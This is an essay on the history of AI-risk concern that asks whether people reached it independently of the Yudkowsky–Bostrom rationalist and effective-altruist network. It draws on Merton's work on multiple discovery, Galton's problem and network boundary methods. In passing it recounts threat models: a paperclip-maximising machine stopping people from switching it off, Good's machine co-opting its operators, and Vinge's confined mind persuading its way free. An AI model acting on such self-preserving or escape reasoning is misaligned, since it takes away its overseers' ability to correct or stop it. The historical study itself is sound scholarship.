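# Independent arrivals at concern about AI risk outside the rationalist and effective-altruist network

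## The network, the earlier warnings and the disputed question

Some people worry that artificial intelligence (AI) may come to outdo humans at most kinds of thinking, and that humans may then be unable to correct or stop it. Writers on the history of this concern disagree about whether it spread from one small network or whether several people reached it separately.

The network has three overlapping parts, though its boundaries are disputed. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence is a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. The rationalist community gathered around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and many of its members took up Yudkowsky's arguments. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, became a main funder of AI safety work.

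The answer affects how much weight the concern deserves. Five people who reached the same conclusion from different starting points add more support to it than a hundred who repeat one person's argument, provided the five did not all read the same books.

### How the network grew

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field. They founded it to build advanced AI, not to warn against it, and until 2006 the institute gave its main purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an advanced AI designed from the start to be benevolent to people. He expected a self-modifying AI to improve itself so fast that it would soon hold nearly absolute physical power, as Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023)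 recount in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field. If he was right, the outcome would depend almost entirely on the goals the AI started with.

At some point the Singularity Institute gave up trying to build such a machine and turned to the dangers of anyone building one, though Burden and colleagues find the date unclear. In an undated position statement, the institute attributed the danger to indifference rather than malice. It argued that human survival takes scarce resources, and that an AI with no ill will may have other uses for them.

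Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's survival and other large questions about its future. Two years earlier he had published the network's best-known example. In it, someone tells a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people in almost every intellectual field, to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine could make more by turning the whole Earth into a paperclip factory. People would object and might switch it off, which would end production, so it also has a reason to keep them from interfering. Capping the order at a million does not help much, because the machine can never be quite certain that it counted correctly and could fill the planet with counting equipment to become slightly more certain.

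The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Yudkowsky's posts there became the initial content of LessWrong, which opened in 2009. The technology investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were the key early funders. Effective altruism took its name around 2011 and drew closer to the AI safety groups from 2013. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. Larger sums came after Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, made AI safety a focus area in 2016. In 2017 it gave $30 million to the AI company OpenAI and $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute.

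By about 2015, anyone interested in the risks of advanced AI was likely to come across the network's books, people or money. The case that others reached this concern independently therefore has to rest mainly on what people wrote before then, and earlier writing is stronger evidence.

### Warnings before 2000

The basic worry is much older than any of these organisations. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he signed "Cellarius". Butler claimed that people were creating their own successors and that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". He called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant. In the same letter he regretted that courtship between steam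 engines still seemed remote, and predicted that the machines would treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need people to feed and repair them.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme, the mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. He cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* as a description of this. In another remark of 1951, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he thought the species would still feel humbled.

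Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made a more exact argument. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) started from existing checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He drew two warnings from this. The first was that when a machine acts faster than its overseers can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". The second was that people who cannot interfere with a running machine had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. A machine that learned war from a badly scored war game might win on points at the cost of national survival, and a bottle factory programmed by its owner for maximum output might bankrupt him with bottles nobody would buy.

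Neither warning requires a superintelligence. Wiener said outright that machines could outperform people at a task without exceeding human intelligence in any way. The bottle factory very closely resembles the paperclip factory, which came 43 years later. When Jonah Sinick brought the article to LessWrong in 2013, in *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, he was "struck by the strong overlap" with what people there had been discussing. His surprise is weak evidence that the community had not been drawing on Wiener.

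I. J. Good, a British statistician, described the mechanism that Yudkowsky and Bostrom later relied on. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper he wrote in 1965, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He favoured building it, and the paper's opening sentence states that human survival depends on doing so early.

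In 1959 Good had already written that the outcome could be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he argued that switching off the power, the remedy Turing had mentioned, might well fail because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He also asked for an association to consider the whole subject. The first such organisation in *Timeline of AI safety* is the Singularity Institute, founded thirty years later.

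Lists of forerunners often include three more people: Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge. Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote an afterword in 1984 to *True Names*, a story by Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the Singularity Institute and posted as lukeprog (2012), groups the afterword with texts on machines that follow their rules faithfully and produce results nobody wanted. Moravec, a roboticist, wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", since even machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition. He nonetheless thought people had very little choice about building them, because only a large and competent culture could hope to survive asteroids, plagues and the other accidents of a long future. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for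 a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He also argued that confinement would not work, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it could, over some years of its own time (minutes of theirs), come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free.

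These seven people did not all think alike. Butler and Moravec half welcomed what they foresaw, and Wiener's main worry would apply even to quite stupid machines. Some of them also drew on earlier writers. Turing and Wiener both named Butler, and Vinge quoted Good at length and noted that John von Neumann had talked of a "singularity" before him. By the 1990s, anyone with access to a library could have put together the case for worry from public sources. A person could therefore easily have become concerned without ever hearing of Yudkowsky, but two people who sound alike may both have taken their ideas from the same source, such as Good.

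### One origin or several

Some recent academic papers cover the origins of AI safety in a single sentence. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that the AI safety paradigm "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, trace the "intellectual roots" of early alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) to the same two men's framing of AI as a threat to human survival.

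Neither team set out to test this. Roytburg and Miller analysed co-authorship in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 to measure how rarely AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as bias. Data that start in 2020 cannot show where an idea came from decades before. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers, and interviewed 17, about the value of research on human subjects. Their remark on origins appears in their literature review, which cites Roytburg and Miller among others, so the two statements may not be independent evidence. The same review traces both AI safety and AI ethics to older work in technology ethics, science and technology studies, and safety engineering. It also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell as an example of the alignment research that grew from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which assumes that his concern came from theirs.

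The single-origin account is plausible as a description of AI safety as an organised field, with institutes, a vocabulary and donors, and Roytburg and Miller's word "paradigm" fits that reading. But Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good all expressed the worry before the network existed, so the account is false if it means that the worry itself began there. The question worth arguing about is whether the people who raised the alarm from the 1990s to about 2015 mostly got their concern, directly or indirectly, from the network.

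Burden and colleagues give a longer history, beginning with Turing, Good, Julius Lukasiewicz (who wrote in 1974 that an ultraintelligent machine might make the human race redundant), von Neumann and Vinge. They call most thought before the turn of the millennium "extremely speculative". They see a shift in the 2000s to more rigorous reasoning, with tools from decision theory, and here they "primarily discuss work by two prominent researchers from this era", Yudkowsky and Bostrom. They also devote a paragraph to Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that AI systems with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources.

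That selection makes sense in the history of a discipline, which covers the people whose work the discipline built on, but it is a poor guide to who else was worried. Such a history leaves out someone who published one alarming book and moved on, or who worked on a neighbouring problem under another name, whether or not they had ever heard of the Singularity Institute. The chapter's section on early ideas also omits Wiener, whose argument rested on working checkers programs and was much less speculative than most.

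Some people inside the network have disputed the single-origin account. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) listed Turing, Good, von Neumann, Minsky and Vinge among those who had discussed an intelligence explosion before them. In his LessWrong timeline of the same year, Muehlhauser denied that the ideas came from "a Few Great Men". When a reader asked why the history mattered, he answered that it could reduce hero worship and help people judge how often others reach such conclusions independently. In 2013 a MIRI blog post described the legal scholar Richard Posner's 2004 discussion of AI risk as apparently "intellectually independent from the Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition".

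This testimony deserves some caution. People in the network have a reason to favor independent agreement, because it makes their own conclusion look sounder, just as critics of effective altruism have a reason to favor a single origin. Muehlhauser's account also supports separate discovery less than it first appears, because he describes ideas that changed gradually as they passed from person to person over many decades, which is still transmission.

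General statements will not take the question much further. It comes down to particular people, what they wrote and when, and whom they had met or read by then. These are the main candidates:

- Hugo de Garis, who worked on building artificial brains, predicted a war among people over whether to create machines of godlike intelligence.
- Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, warned in the 1990s that machines could come to dominate people.
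- Bill Hibbard, an American computer scientist, published *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002.
- Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000, three months before the Singularity Institute existed.
- Machine ethicists, who study how to build machines that follow ethical principles, took their field's name from a 1987 article by Mitchell Waldrop and held a symposium on it in 2005.
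- Robot ethicists and arms-control campaigners asked who answers for a weapon that selects its own targets.
- Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, came to argue that his own field gives machines objectives in an unsafe way.
- Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI, a technology whose risks they also discussed.
- Stephen Hawking, Martin Rees and other eminent scientists lent their names to warnings and new institutes between 2012 and 2015.

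## What counts as arriving independently

Whether Stuart Russell or Hugo de Garis became worried about AI on his own depends on which worry one means. "Concern about AI" covers at least five claims:

1. Machines may come to exceed human intelligence.
2. People could lose control of the machines they build, so that nobody can correct or stop them.
3. This could end humanity.
4. There is a specific reason to expect it. For example, somebody may specify a machine's objective badly, or a machine that pursues a goal may resist shutdown because it cannot reach the goal once it is off.
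5. Research that starts now could help.

A person can hold some of these claims without the others. Wiener's warnings did not depend on the first claim, and Moravec could see a threat to human existence without expecting research to help. An engineer may want research on badly specified objectives because warehouse robots keep breaking things, without thinking about extinction.

Reaching some of these claims alone is also much less remarkable than reaching others. By the 1990s anyone who went to the cinema could have picked up the idea that machines would outdo people and turn on them. A specific reason to expect this, or a belief that research could already help, is harder to find, so arriving at either independently would be more interesting. Critics who trace the concern to Yudkowsky and Bostrom probably have the last three claims in mind.

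Dates matter for the same reason. Someone might conclude in 1990 that machines would overtake people and then, in 2008, get the idea that this could end humanity from an essay by Bostrom. That person arrived independently at the first claim but not the second. An arrival therefore counts as independent only for a particular claim and date. The person must have held the claim by that date and not have got it from the network, directly or through someone else.

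The person must also have asserted the claim. Anyone who knows the paperclip story can find hints of it in many older texts, but a hint that only later readers notice is poor evidence of what the writer believed.

### Rediscovery and copying

The sociologist Robert K. Merton, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), used the word "multiples" for similar discoveries by scientists who worked independently of one another, whether at the same time or many years apart. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, had listed about 150 of them. The usual explanation is that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people turn their attention to the problem. Merton noted that this explanation was itself a multiple, and listed Macaulay, Engels and Einstein among the people who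 had come upon it.

Merton (1961) had gone further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, proposing that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that "singletons", discoveries only one person ever made, are what need special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work, describes his example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. A discovery may also be credited to one person because that person published before the others finished. The historian John Hedley Brooke summarises this as the view that singletons are "merely forestalled multiples", and gives Darwin, with Wallace close behind him, as the obvious case.

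The problem with this view is that almost any discovery made by one person can be described as one that others would have made if they had not been beaten to it. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy raises a related objection to the lists of multiple discoveries, that anecdotes about people inventing the same thing independently show only that this can happen. Merton himself conceded that historians usually do not know how many people worked on a problem without solving it.

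A simple model shows why that missing number matters. Suppose many researchers each have a small, independent chance of making a given discovery. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is one discoverer per discovery, about 37 per cent of possible discoveries will have no discoverer, 37 per cent will have one, and 26 per cent will have two or more. Historians could then compile long lists of multiples even though scientists had missed more than a third of the possible discoveries. So even many independent arrivals would not show that an idea was inevitable.

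Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that separately displaced the same older paper in later citations. They support Merton's argument that discoveries arise from historical context more than from individual genius, but their results do not fit the Poisson model, because a few discoveries have far more co-discoverers than separate chances would produce. Their method identifies papers that later readers use for the same purpose, but it does not show that the people who wrote them had never talked.

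Anthropologists had faced this problem decades earlier. In 1889 Edward Tylor's *On a method of investigating the development of institutions* compared marriage and descent customs across some 350 societies and inferred a general sequence through which societies develop. The statistician Francis Galton objected in *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'* that the societies might not be independent cases. Two tribes with the same custom may have developed it separately, but one may have borrowed it from the other, or both may have inherited it from the same ancestors. If the custom was borrowed or inherited, the second tribe adds little evidence.

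Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. George Murdock and Douglas White later assembled a standard sample of 186 societies, chosen to be as unrelated as possible. After a rough correction for the remaining similarities, the sample is equivalent to only 58 to 107 independent societies, depending on the trait.

The same possibilities arise when two people agree. In a multiple discovery, neither got the idea from the other. In diffusion, one passed it to the other, perhaps through print or an intermediary. With a common source, both took it from a third person or text. Hidden influence is diffusion that the recipient usually leaves out when explaining where the idea came from. When the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson was accused of plagiarising Adam Smith's lectures, he claimed a common source. According to Merton, he admitted taking many notions from a French author and said that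 Smith "had been there before him".

Someone who learned of the intelligence explosion from Good's paper in 1970 counts as an independent arrival, because the Singularity Institute did not yet exist. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom also relied on Good's mechanism, so if Good was wrong about it, all three are wrong. One such case is enough to refute the claim that everyone got the concern from the network, but it adds hardly any reason to believe that the concern is correct.

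### Darwin and Wallace

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace are the standard example of multiple discovery, and both had read Thomas Malthus. In his essay on population, Malthus argued that the human population tends to grow faster than the food supply, so hunger and disease hold it down. Darwin read the essay in the autumn of 1838 and saw that the same pressure would preserve useful variations in animals and plants. He wrote out his theory in 1842 and again in 1844 but published neither. Wallace had read Malthus in the 1840s. He remembered the argument during a fever in the Malay Archipelago in early 1858, drew the same conclusion, and posted an essay on it to Darwin.

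Whether Darwin and Wallace were independent depends on the claim. Earlier writers had already defended in print the idea that species change. Darwin and Wallace both took from Malthus the premise that more creatures are born than can survive. They got from that premise to natural selection independently, Darwin by 1838 and Wallace by 1858.

Darwin and Wallace had also been in touch. Wallace had read Darwin's journal of the *Beagle* voyage, and in 1857 Darwin told him in a letter that he had been working on the question of species for twenty years, but did not explain his theory. If any contact ruled out independence, Wallace would not count as having arrived independently. That seems too strict, because knowing that a famous naturalist has a theory gives someone some encouragement to look for one but does not tell them what it is.

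Darwin and Wallace's agreement was still weaker evidence for natural selection than two wholly separate arguments would have been. Both men had travelled widely as collectors, both had read the geologist Charles Lyell, and both started from Malthus. A serious mistake in that shared premise would have damaged both arguments.

### Five tests and how each can fail

Dates can give the firmest evidence of independence. If someone printed a claim before anybody in the network had stated it, the claim did not come from the network. But publishing later does not show that someone borrowed the claim. If Wallace had sent his essay straight to a journal and a fire had destroyed Darwin's papers, Darwin would have published second, and historians might well have thought he borrowed the idea from Wallace. The network's own dates also need care, since people can write and talk for years before they found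 an institute.

Letters, meetings, shared conferences and mailing-list posts can show that two people were in contact, and so that one could have learned from the other. They seldom show what information passed between the two, or in which direction. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner, published a version of natural selection in an 1831 book on timber for warships, and the naturalist John Loudon reviewed the book in 1832. At least one naturalist therefore knew of Matthew's argument long before Darwin and Wallace published. The review weakens any claim that no naturalist could have known of the argument, but it does not show that Darwin had seen the book.

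The lack of any record of influence is even weaker evidence of independence. It is easier to trace the influences on people who argued online, because mailing lists often leave archives, unlike conversations over dinner.

The third test, citation, has the advantage that the writer names the source. But people also cite works they found after making up their minds, because a famous name helps or a referee asked for it. They also leave out real sources, and not always dishonestly. Merton reports that Pitirim Sorokin, a sociologist who attacked his colleagues for passing off old ideas as new, thought deliberate plagiarists were "an insignificant fraction" of the offenders. Sorokin blamed most of the failures on ignorance of earlier work. Once an idea is familiar enough, hardly anybody cites a source for it.

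The fourth test is whether the texts share distinctive wording or mistakes. Editors of old manuscripts rely on it. Two scribes could copy a sentence correctly from any sound manuscript, but if both drop the same line or garble the same word in the same way, one probably copied the other or both copied the same faulty text. Courts have used a rougher version. In *Simms v. Stanton*, an 1896 case between two writers on physiognomy (the reading of character from faces), the defendant said that her books came from independent study. The judge found the two sides' testimony impossible to reconcile and compared the books.

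A writer on AI who used the phrase "Friendly AI", or described a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips, was very likely influenced by the network. The phrase "intelligence explosion" is much weaker evidence of influence, because Good had already used it in print. Even a strong match may mean only that the writer and the network drew on a common source. Merton also notes that people have sometimes made the same mistake independently, so a shared mistake suggests a connection only if it is an odd one.

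A borrower can escape this test by changing the words. The Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca believed that Vilfredo Pareto had taken his theory of the "political class" and renamed it the "elite". Mosca complained that plagiarism is harder to establish in the social sciences than in literature, because in the social sciences the concept matters more than the form, and anyone can repeat a concept in other words. He accepted that two other contemporaries had reached much the same conclusions independently, so he was not simply hostile to rivals. The same difficulty applies to most arguments about AI, which are easy to paraphrase.

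Finally, one can ask whether the person would have reached the same concern anyway. Earlier work heading towards the claim is some evidence of this, and so are colleagues with the same training who reached it without any contact. But nobody can rerun the history, and in hindsight almost any career seems to lead to where it ended. Even if the person would have reached the concern anyway, that would not make the arrival independent. A roboticist who was a month away from seeing why a machine might resist shutdown, and then read the argument on a blog, got it from the blog. The network mattered less in that case, though, because the roboticist would have become worried without it.

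Only dates can prove that the network did not influence a person. The other tests may find evidence of influence or fail to find it. For people who wrote after about 2000, the strongest finding will often be that there is no sign of contact with the network up to a certain date.

### Memory and motives

People may be honestly mistaken about where they got their ideas, so simply asking them can give the wrong answer. Merton discusses cryptomnesia, in which someone remembers an idea, forgets having met it before, and takes it for new. In his example, the statisticians W. Allen Wallis and Harry Roberts numbered the tables in their 1956 textbook by page, which made them easy to find. An economist wrote to tell Wallis that a 1932 handbook had used the same system. Wallis replied that the handbook was almost certainly in his office, among the books his predecessor had left him. He did not recall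 ever looking in it, but he thought there was a real possibility that he had done so, noticed the system and forgotten where he saw it.

Wallis could not work out where a numbering scheme came from, even though the likely source was on his own shelf. Someone trying in 2015 to remember where he first heard, around 1998, that AI might be dangerous has a harder task. A person who knows about cryptomnesia may also make the opposite mistake and assume he took an idea from someone else when he didn't.

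People also want credit for being first. Darwin complained that it seemed hard to lose a priority "of many years' standing", and days later wrote to Lyell that it was "miserable in me to care at all about priority". Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Sigmund Freud showed an interest in priority, although Ernest Jones's biography says he never did. From cases like these, Merton drew the rule of thumb that if a biography says its subject did not care about priority, a priority dispute will probably turn up a few pages later.

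Disputes over priority have become less common. Merton and Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries and found strenuous conflicts over priority in 92 per cent of those before 1700, 72 per cent of those from the eighteenth century, and 33 per cent of those from the first half of the twentieth. Merton suggested that scientists may have come to expect others to make the same discoveries. If he was right, the absence of a dispute in recent decades is poor evidence that nobody else had the idea, or that nobody borrowed it.

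People may have reasons to deny or exaggerate the network's influence on their concern about AI risk. A professor in 2008 might not have wanted to credit a self-taught blogger. By 2017, when funders close to the network were giving away millions of dollars, a grant applicant had some reason to stress the connection. Statements from the time therefore deserve more weight than later recollections, and an admission against the speaker's interest deserves more weight than a convenient one.

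### How much several agreeing people add

Galton's objection can be put in numbers. Suppose that n people each estimate how dangerous AI is. Each person's error has the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two people have the same correlation, r. To get the variance of their average, add n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², then divide by n²:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m fully independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent people whose evidence the n correlated people carry:

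m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The values of r below are illustrative.

| Correlation (r) | Five people count as | A hundred people count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The equivalent number of independent people never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation, however many people are added. At a correlation of 0.8, going from five people to a hundred raises that number by about 0.05.

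In real groups, some people's errors are more closely correlated than others'. Suppose that three of the five have read the same book, so that their errors correlate at 0.8, and that the other two have no connection with them or with each other. The three readers count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent people, and the whole group counts as about 3.2. Adding another unconnected person would raise the total by 1, while adding ten more readers of the book would raise it by less than 0.1.

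Nobody has measured r for people who worry about AI, and measuring it would be hard because the errors in their forecasts are not yet known. Even for people who never met, r is unlikely to be zero. Merton argued that scientists who are far apart and make the same discovery are responding to "much the same social and intellectual forces". For AI, those forces include the same films, the same steady improvement in computers, and possibly an old human habit of fearing whatever might replace us. Documents can show that two people did not copy each other, but they are much less useful for showing whether something in their shared culture misled them both.

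## Where the network begins and ends

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an argument about self-protecting AI systems in 2008. Whether he reached it independently depends on who counts as part of the network. He was not on the Singularity Institute's staff, but he had spoken at a conference the institute organised in 2007.

At least three boundaries are reasonable. The middle one includes everyone in the narrow one, and the broad one includes everyone in both.

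| Boundary | Who belongs | Earliest possible membership |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Staff, fellows and donors of the Singularity Institute | 2000 |
| Middle | Also regular writers on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, and staff and grantees of effective-altruist organisations | For the added groups: 2005 (the Oxford institute), 2006 and 2009 (the blogs), about 2011 (effective altruism) |
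| Broad | Also the extropians, the SL4 mailing list, the Foresight Institute, and speakers at the Singularity Summits and the early AGI conferences | For the added groups: 1986 (Foresight), 1988 (the extropians), 2006 (the first Summit) |

The extropians were technology enthusiasts, many of them in California, who discussed life extension, space settlement and machine minds in a magazine and later on an email list. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky ran SL4, an email list for people who already took superintelligence seriously. The Singularity Summits were the Singularity Institute's public conferences. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, helped start the conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of thinking.

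The broad network is fourteen years older than the narrow one, and Yudkowsky posted to the extropians' list before he had an institute. If a programmer picked up a worry about superintelligence from that list in 1995, the narrow boundary would place her source outside the network, and she and Yudkowsky may have had that source in common. Under the broad boundary, she got the worry from the network, even if Yudkowsky had not yet read the list.

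The broad rule also includes people who rejected the concern. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a prominent sceptic about machines taking over, spoke at the 2007 Summit. His appearance shows that he could have heard the argument there, but not whether he believed it.

### Membership needs a date

Effective altruism had no name or organisations in 2000, so nobody could belong to it then. Someone who took a grant from an effective-altruist funder in 2017 belongs to the middle network from that year, but the grant doesn't show where that person's concern came from in 1999. Funders often look for people who already work on a problem, so the concern may well have come before the grant. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI shows contact by 2017, but it can't explain why the founders started OpenAI in 2015.

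Donations need the same care. Jaan Tallinn, who belongs to the narrow network as a donor, later co-founded a research centre in Cambridge. His co-founders were therefore in contact with the network by then, whatever they had thought before meeting him.

### How sociologists choose a boundary

Sociologists who map friendships or political elites have to decide whom to include before they can measure anything. In 1983 Edward Laumann, Peter Marsden and David Prensky called this the boundary specification problem. A realist puts the boundary where the members think it is, while a nominalist draws it to suit the research question, whether or not the people inside think of themselves as a group. *On Network Theory*, a review of the field, attributes some of the confusion about what a network is to these two perspectives.

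The realist approach works badly here because many people who have read LessWrong for years would deny being "rationalists", and some have reasons to emphasize or downplay the connection.

The nominalist approach depends on having a clear question. Laumann and his co-authors argued that network data are valid only if the boundary fits the social system or mechanism under study, as Small, Perry and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Boundary Specification Problem in Network Analysis*. When the question is where a person's worry came from, the mechanism is an argument passing from one person to another, so exposure matters more than formal membership. A student who reads every post on LessWrong without opening an account is far more exposed than a donor who writes one cheque. But the student leaves no public record, so historians rely on staff lists and conference programmes instead.

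Marin and Wellman (2011) describe the difficulty of deciding who counts as a researcher on heart disease, and credit Laumann and his co-authors with three ways of settling such questions. An analyst can include everyone who holds a certain position, such as membership of an organisation, include everyone who took part in certain events, or start with a few obvious members and add the people who have ties to them. The narrow boundary uses position, and the rule about Summit speakers uses events. The third method could start with Yudkowsky and Bostrom and add the people they wrote to, then the people those people wrote to. This would follow the routes of influence more closely, but it has no natural stopping point, and after a few steps it would probably include much of computer science.

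### Five people near the line

The dates below show when each of five people came inside each boundary.

| Person | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | No | 2005 | 1996 or earlier |
| Robin Hanson | No | 2006 | 1994 or earlier |
| Ben Goertzel | Late 2000s | Late 2000s | 2006 or earlier |
| Steve Omohundro | No | No | 2007 |
| Eric Horvitz | No | None known by 2009 | None known by 2009 |

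Under the narrow boundary, Bostrom is an outsider because he only advised the Singularity Institute. If advisers count, he and Omohundro are both insiders. The narrow boundary is a problem for anyone who names Bostrom and Yudkowsky as the joint origin of the concern, because it makes them two separate origins whose agreement needs explaining. Both men posted to the extropians' list in the 1990s, which may partly explain it.

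Bostrom argued in a 1998 paper that superintelligence could arrive early in the 21st century. He therefore held the first of the five claims, that machines may come to exceed human intelligence, before the Singularity Institute existed. His 2002 paper on threats to human survival included a badly programmed superintelligence among them and cited Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI. By then Bostrom had encountered Yudkowsky's thinking on the claims that AI could end humanity and that there is a specific reason to expect this, but we can't tell from the citation whether he had already thought of them himself.

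The choice matters because recent writers give Bostrom so much credit. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) credits him with first describing alignment as an effort to prevent harm, separate from making AI more capable, and lists Stuart Russell among those who developed the idea later. The earliest Bostrom work it cites for this dates from 2011, half a century after Wiener's article.

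Hanson had written for the extropians' magazine by 1994, so under the broad boundary he was probably a member before Yudkowsky, and he may have influenced Yudkowsky somewhat. In 2008 the two debated on Overcoming Bias whether a single AI could quickly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson thought it very unlikely. He is central to the history of the rationalist community, but he disputes the argument that outsiders most associate with it, so he shouldn't add much to a count of people worried about AI risk.

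Goertzel meets even the narrow rule because he was the Singularity Institute's director of research in the late 2000s. In 2010 he published "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which rejected the claim that an advanced AI would almost certainly destroy humanity unless its builders had proved it Friendly. Goertzel had run his own AI company from the 1990s and had employed Shane Legg there, who later co-founded DeepMind. Legg's job does not count as contact with the Singularity Institute, because Goertzel joined the institute years later.

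On the narrow and middle boundaries, Omohundro looks like a strong example of independent arrival, because he had a specific reason for concern. However, in his 2008 paper he thanks Yudkowsky and Goertzel, among others, for discussing the ideas with him. Yudkowsky had been writing about the goals of self-improving AI since at least 2001, so the dates don't settle whether Omohundro reached the argument independently. He had worked on machine learning for decades and could well have found it himself, but there is no record of what they learned from each other.

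Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who convened a panel on AI's long-term future for the field's main professional society in 2008, seems to fall outside all three boundaries. That doesn't make him an independent arrival, because newspapers and popular books were by then discussing machines that might outgrow human control, and someone could encounter the argument there without ever meeting a member of the network.

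### What two studies of the field measured

At Princeton in 2022, Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society, and four colleagues began studying the AI safety community. They started with the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was then giving money to the field. In their ethnography *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they examined four places where the community forms: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter enormously) had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

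This comes close to the middle boundary, which Ahmed's own observations show is blurred. Some of the Future Fund's grants paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that these professors saw the money as "just a grant" and did not look into the ideas behind it. She also met people wearing effective-altruist merchandise who liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas. A rule that counts every grantee would include the professors but might exclude the people wearing the merchandise, who were probably more exposed to the arguments.

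The study is better evidence that people within the network drew on common sources. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that members came mostly from a few subjects, including computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, and read the same handful of books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. But the team chose not to explore parallel communities in depth, so their work can't show that worried people elsewhere got their ideas from the network.

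Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, and had a language model remove the irrelevant ones. Based on the keywords, 2,874 of the remaining papers dealt only with safety, 2,959 only with ethics, and 609 with both. They then mapped which authors had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

In the resulting map, 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined authors in the same category. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were linked within five steps of co-authorship, against 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels at random. The two fields do seem to be separate. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but this is only weak evidence that a few people hold the fields together,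 because the figure was still 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels. Most of that concentration would therefore exist in this network even if the labels meant nothing.

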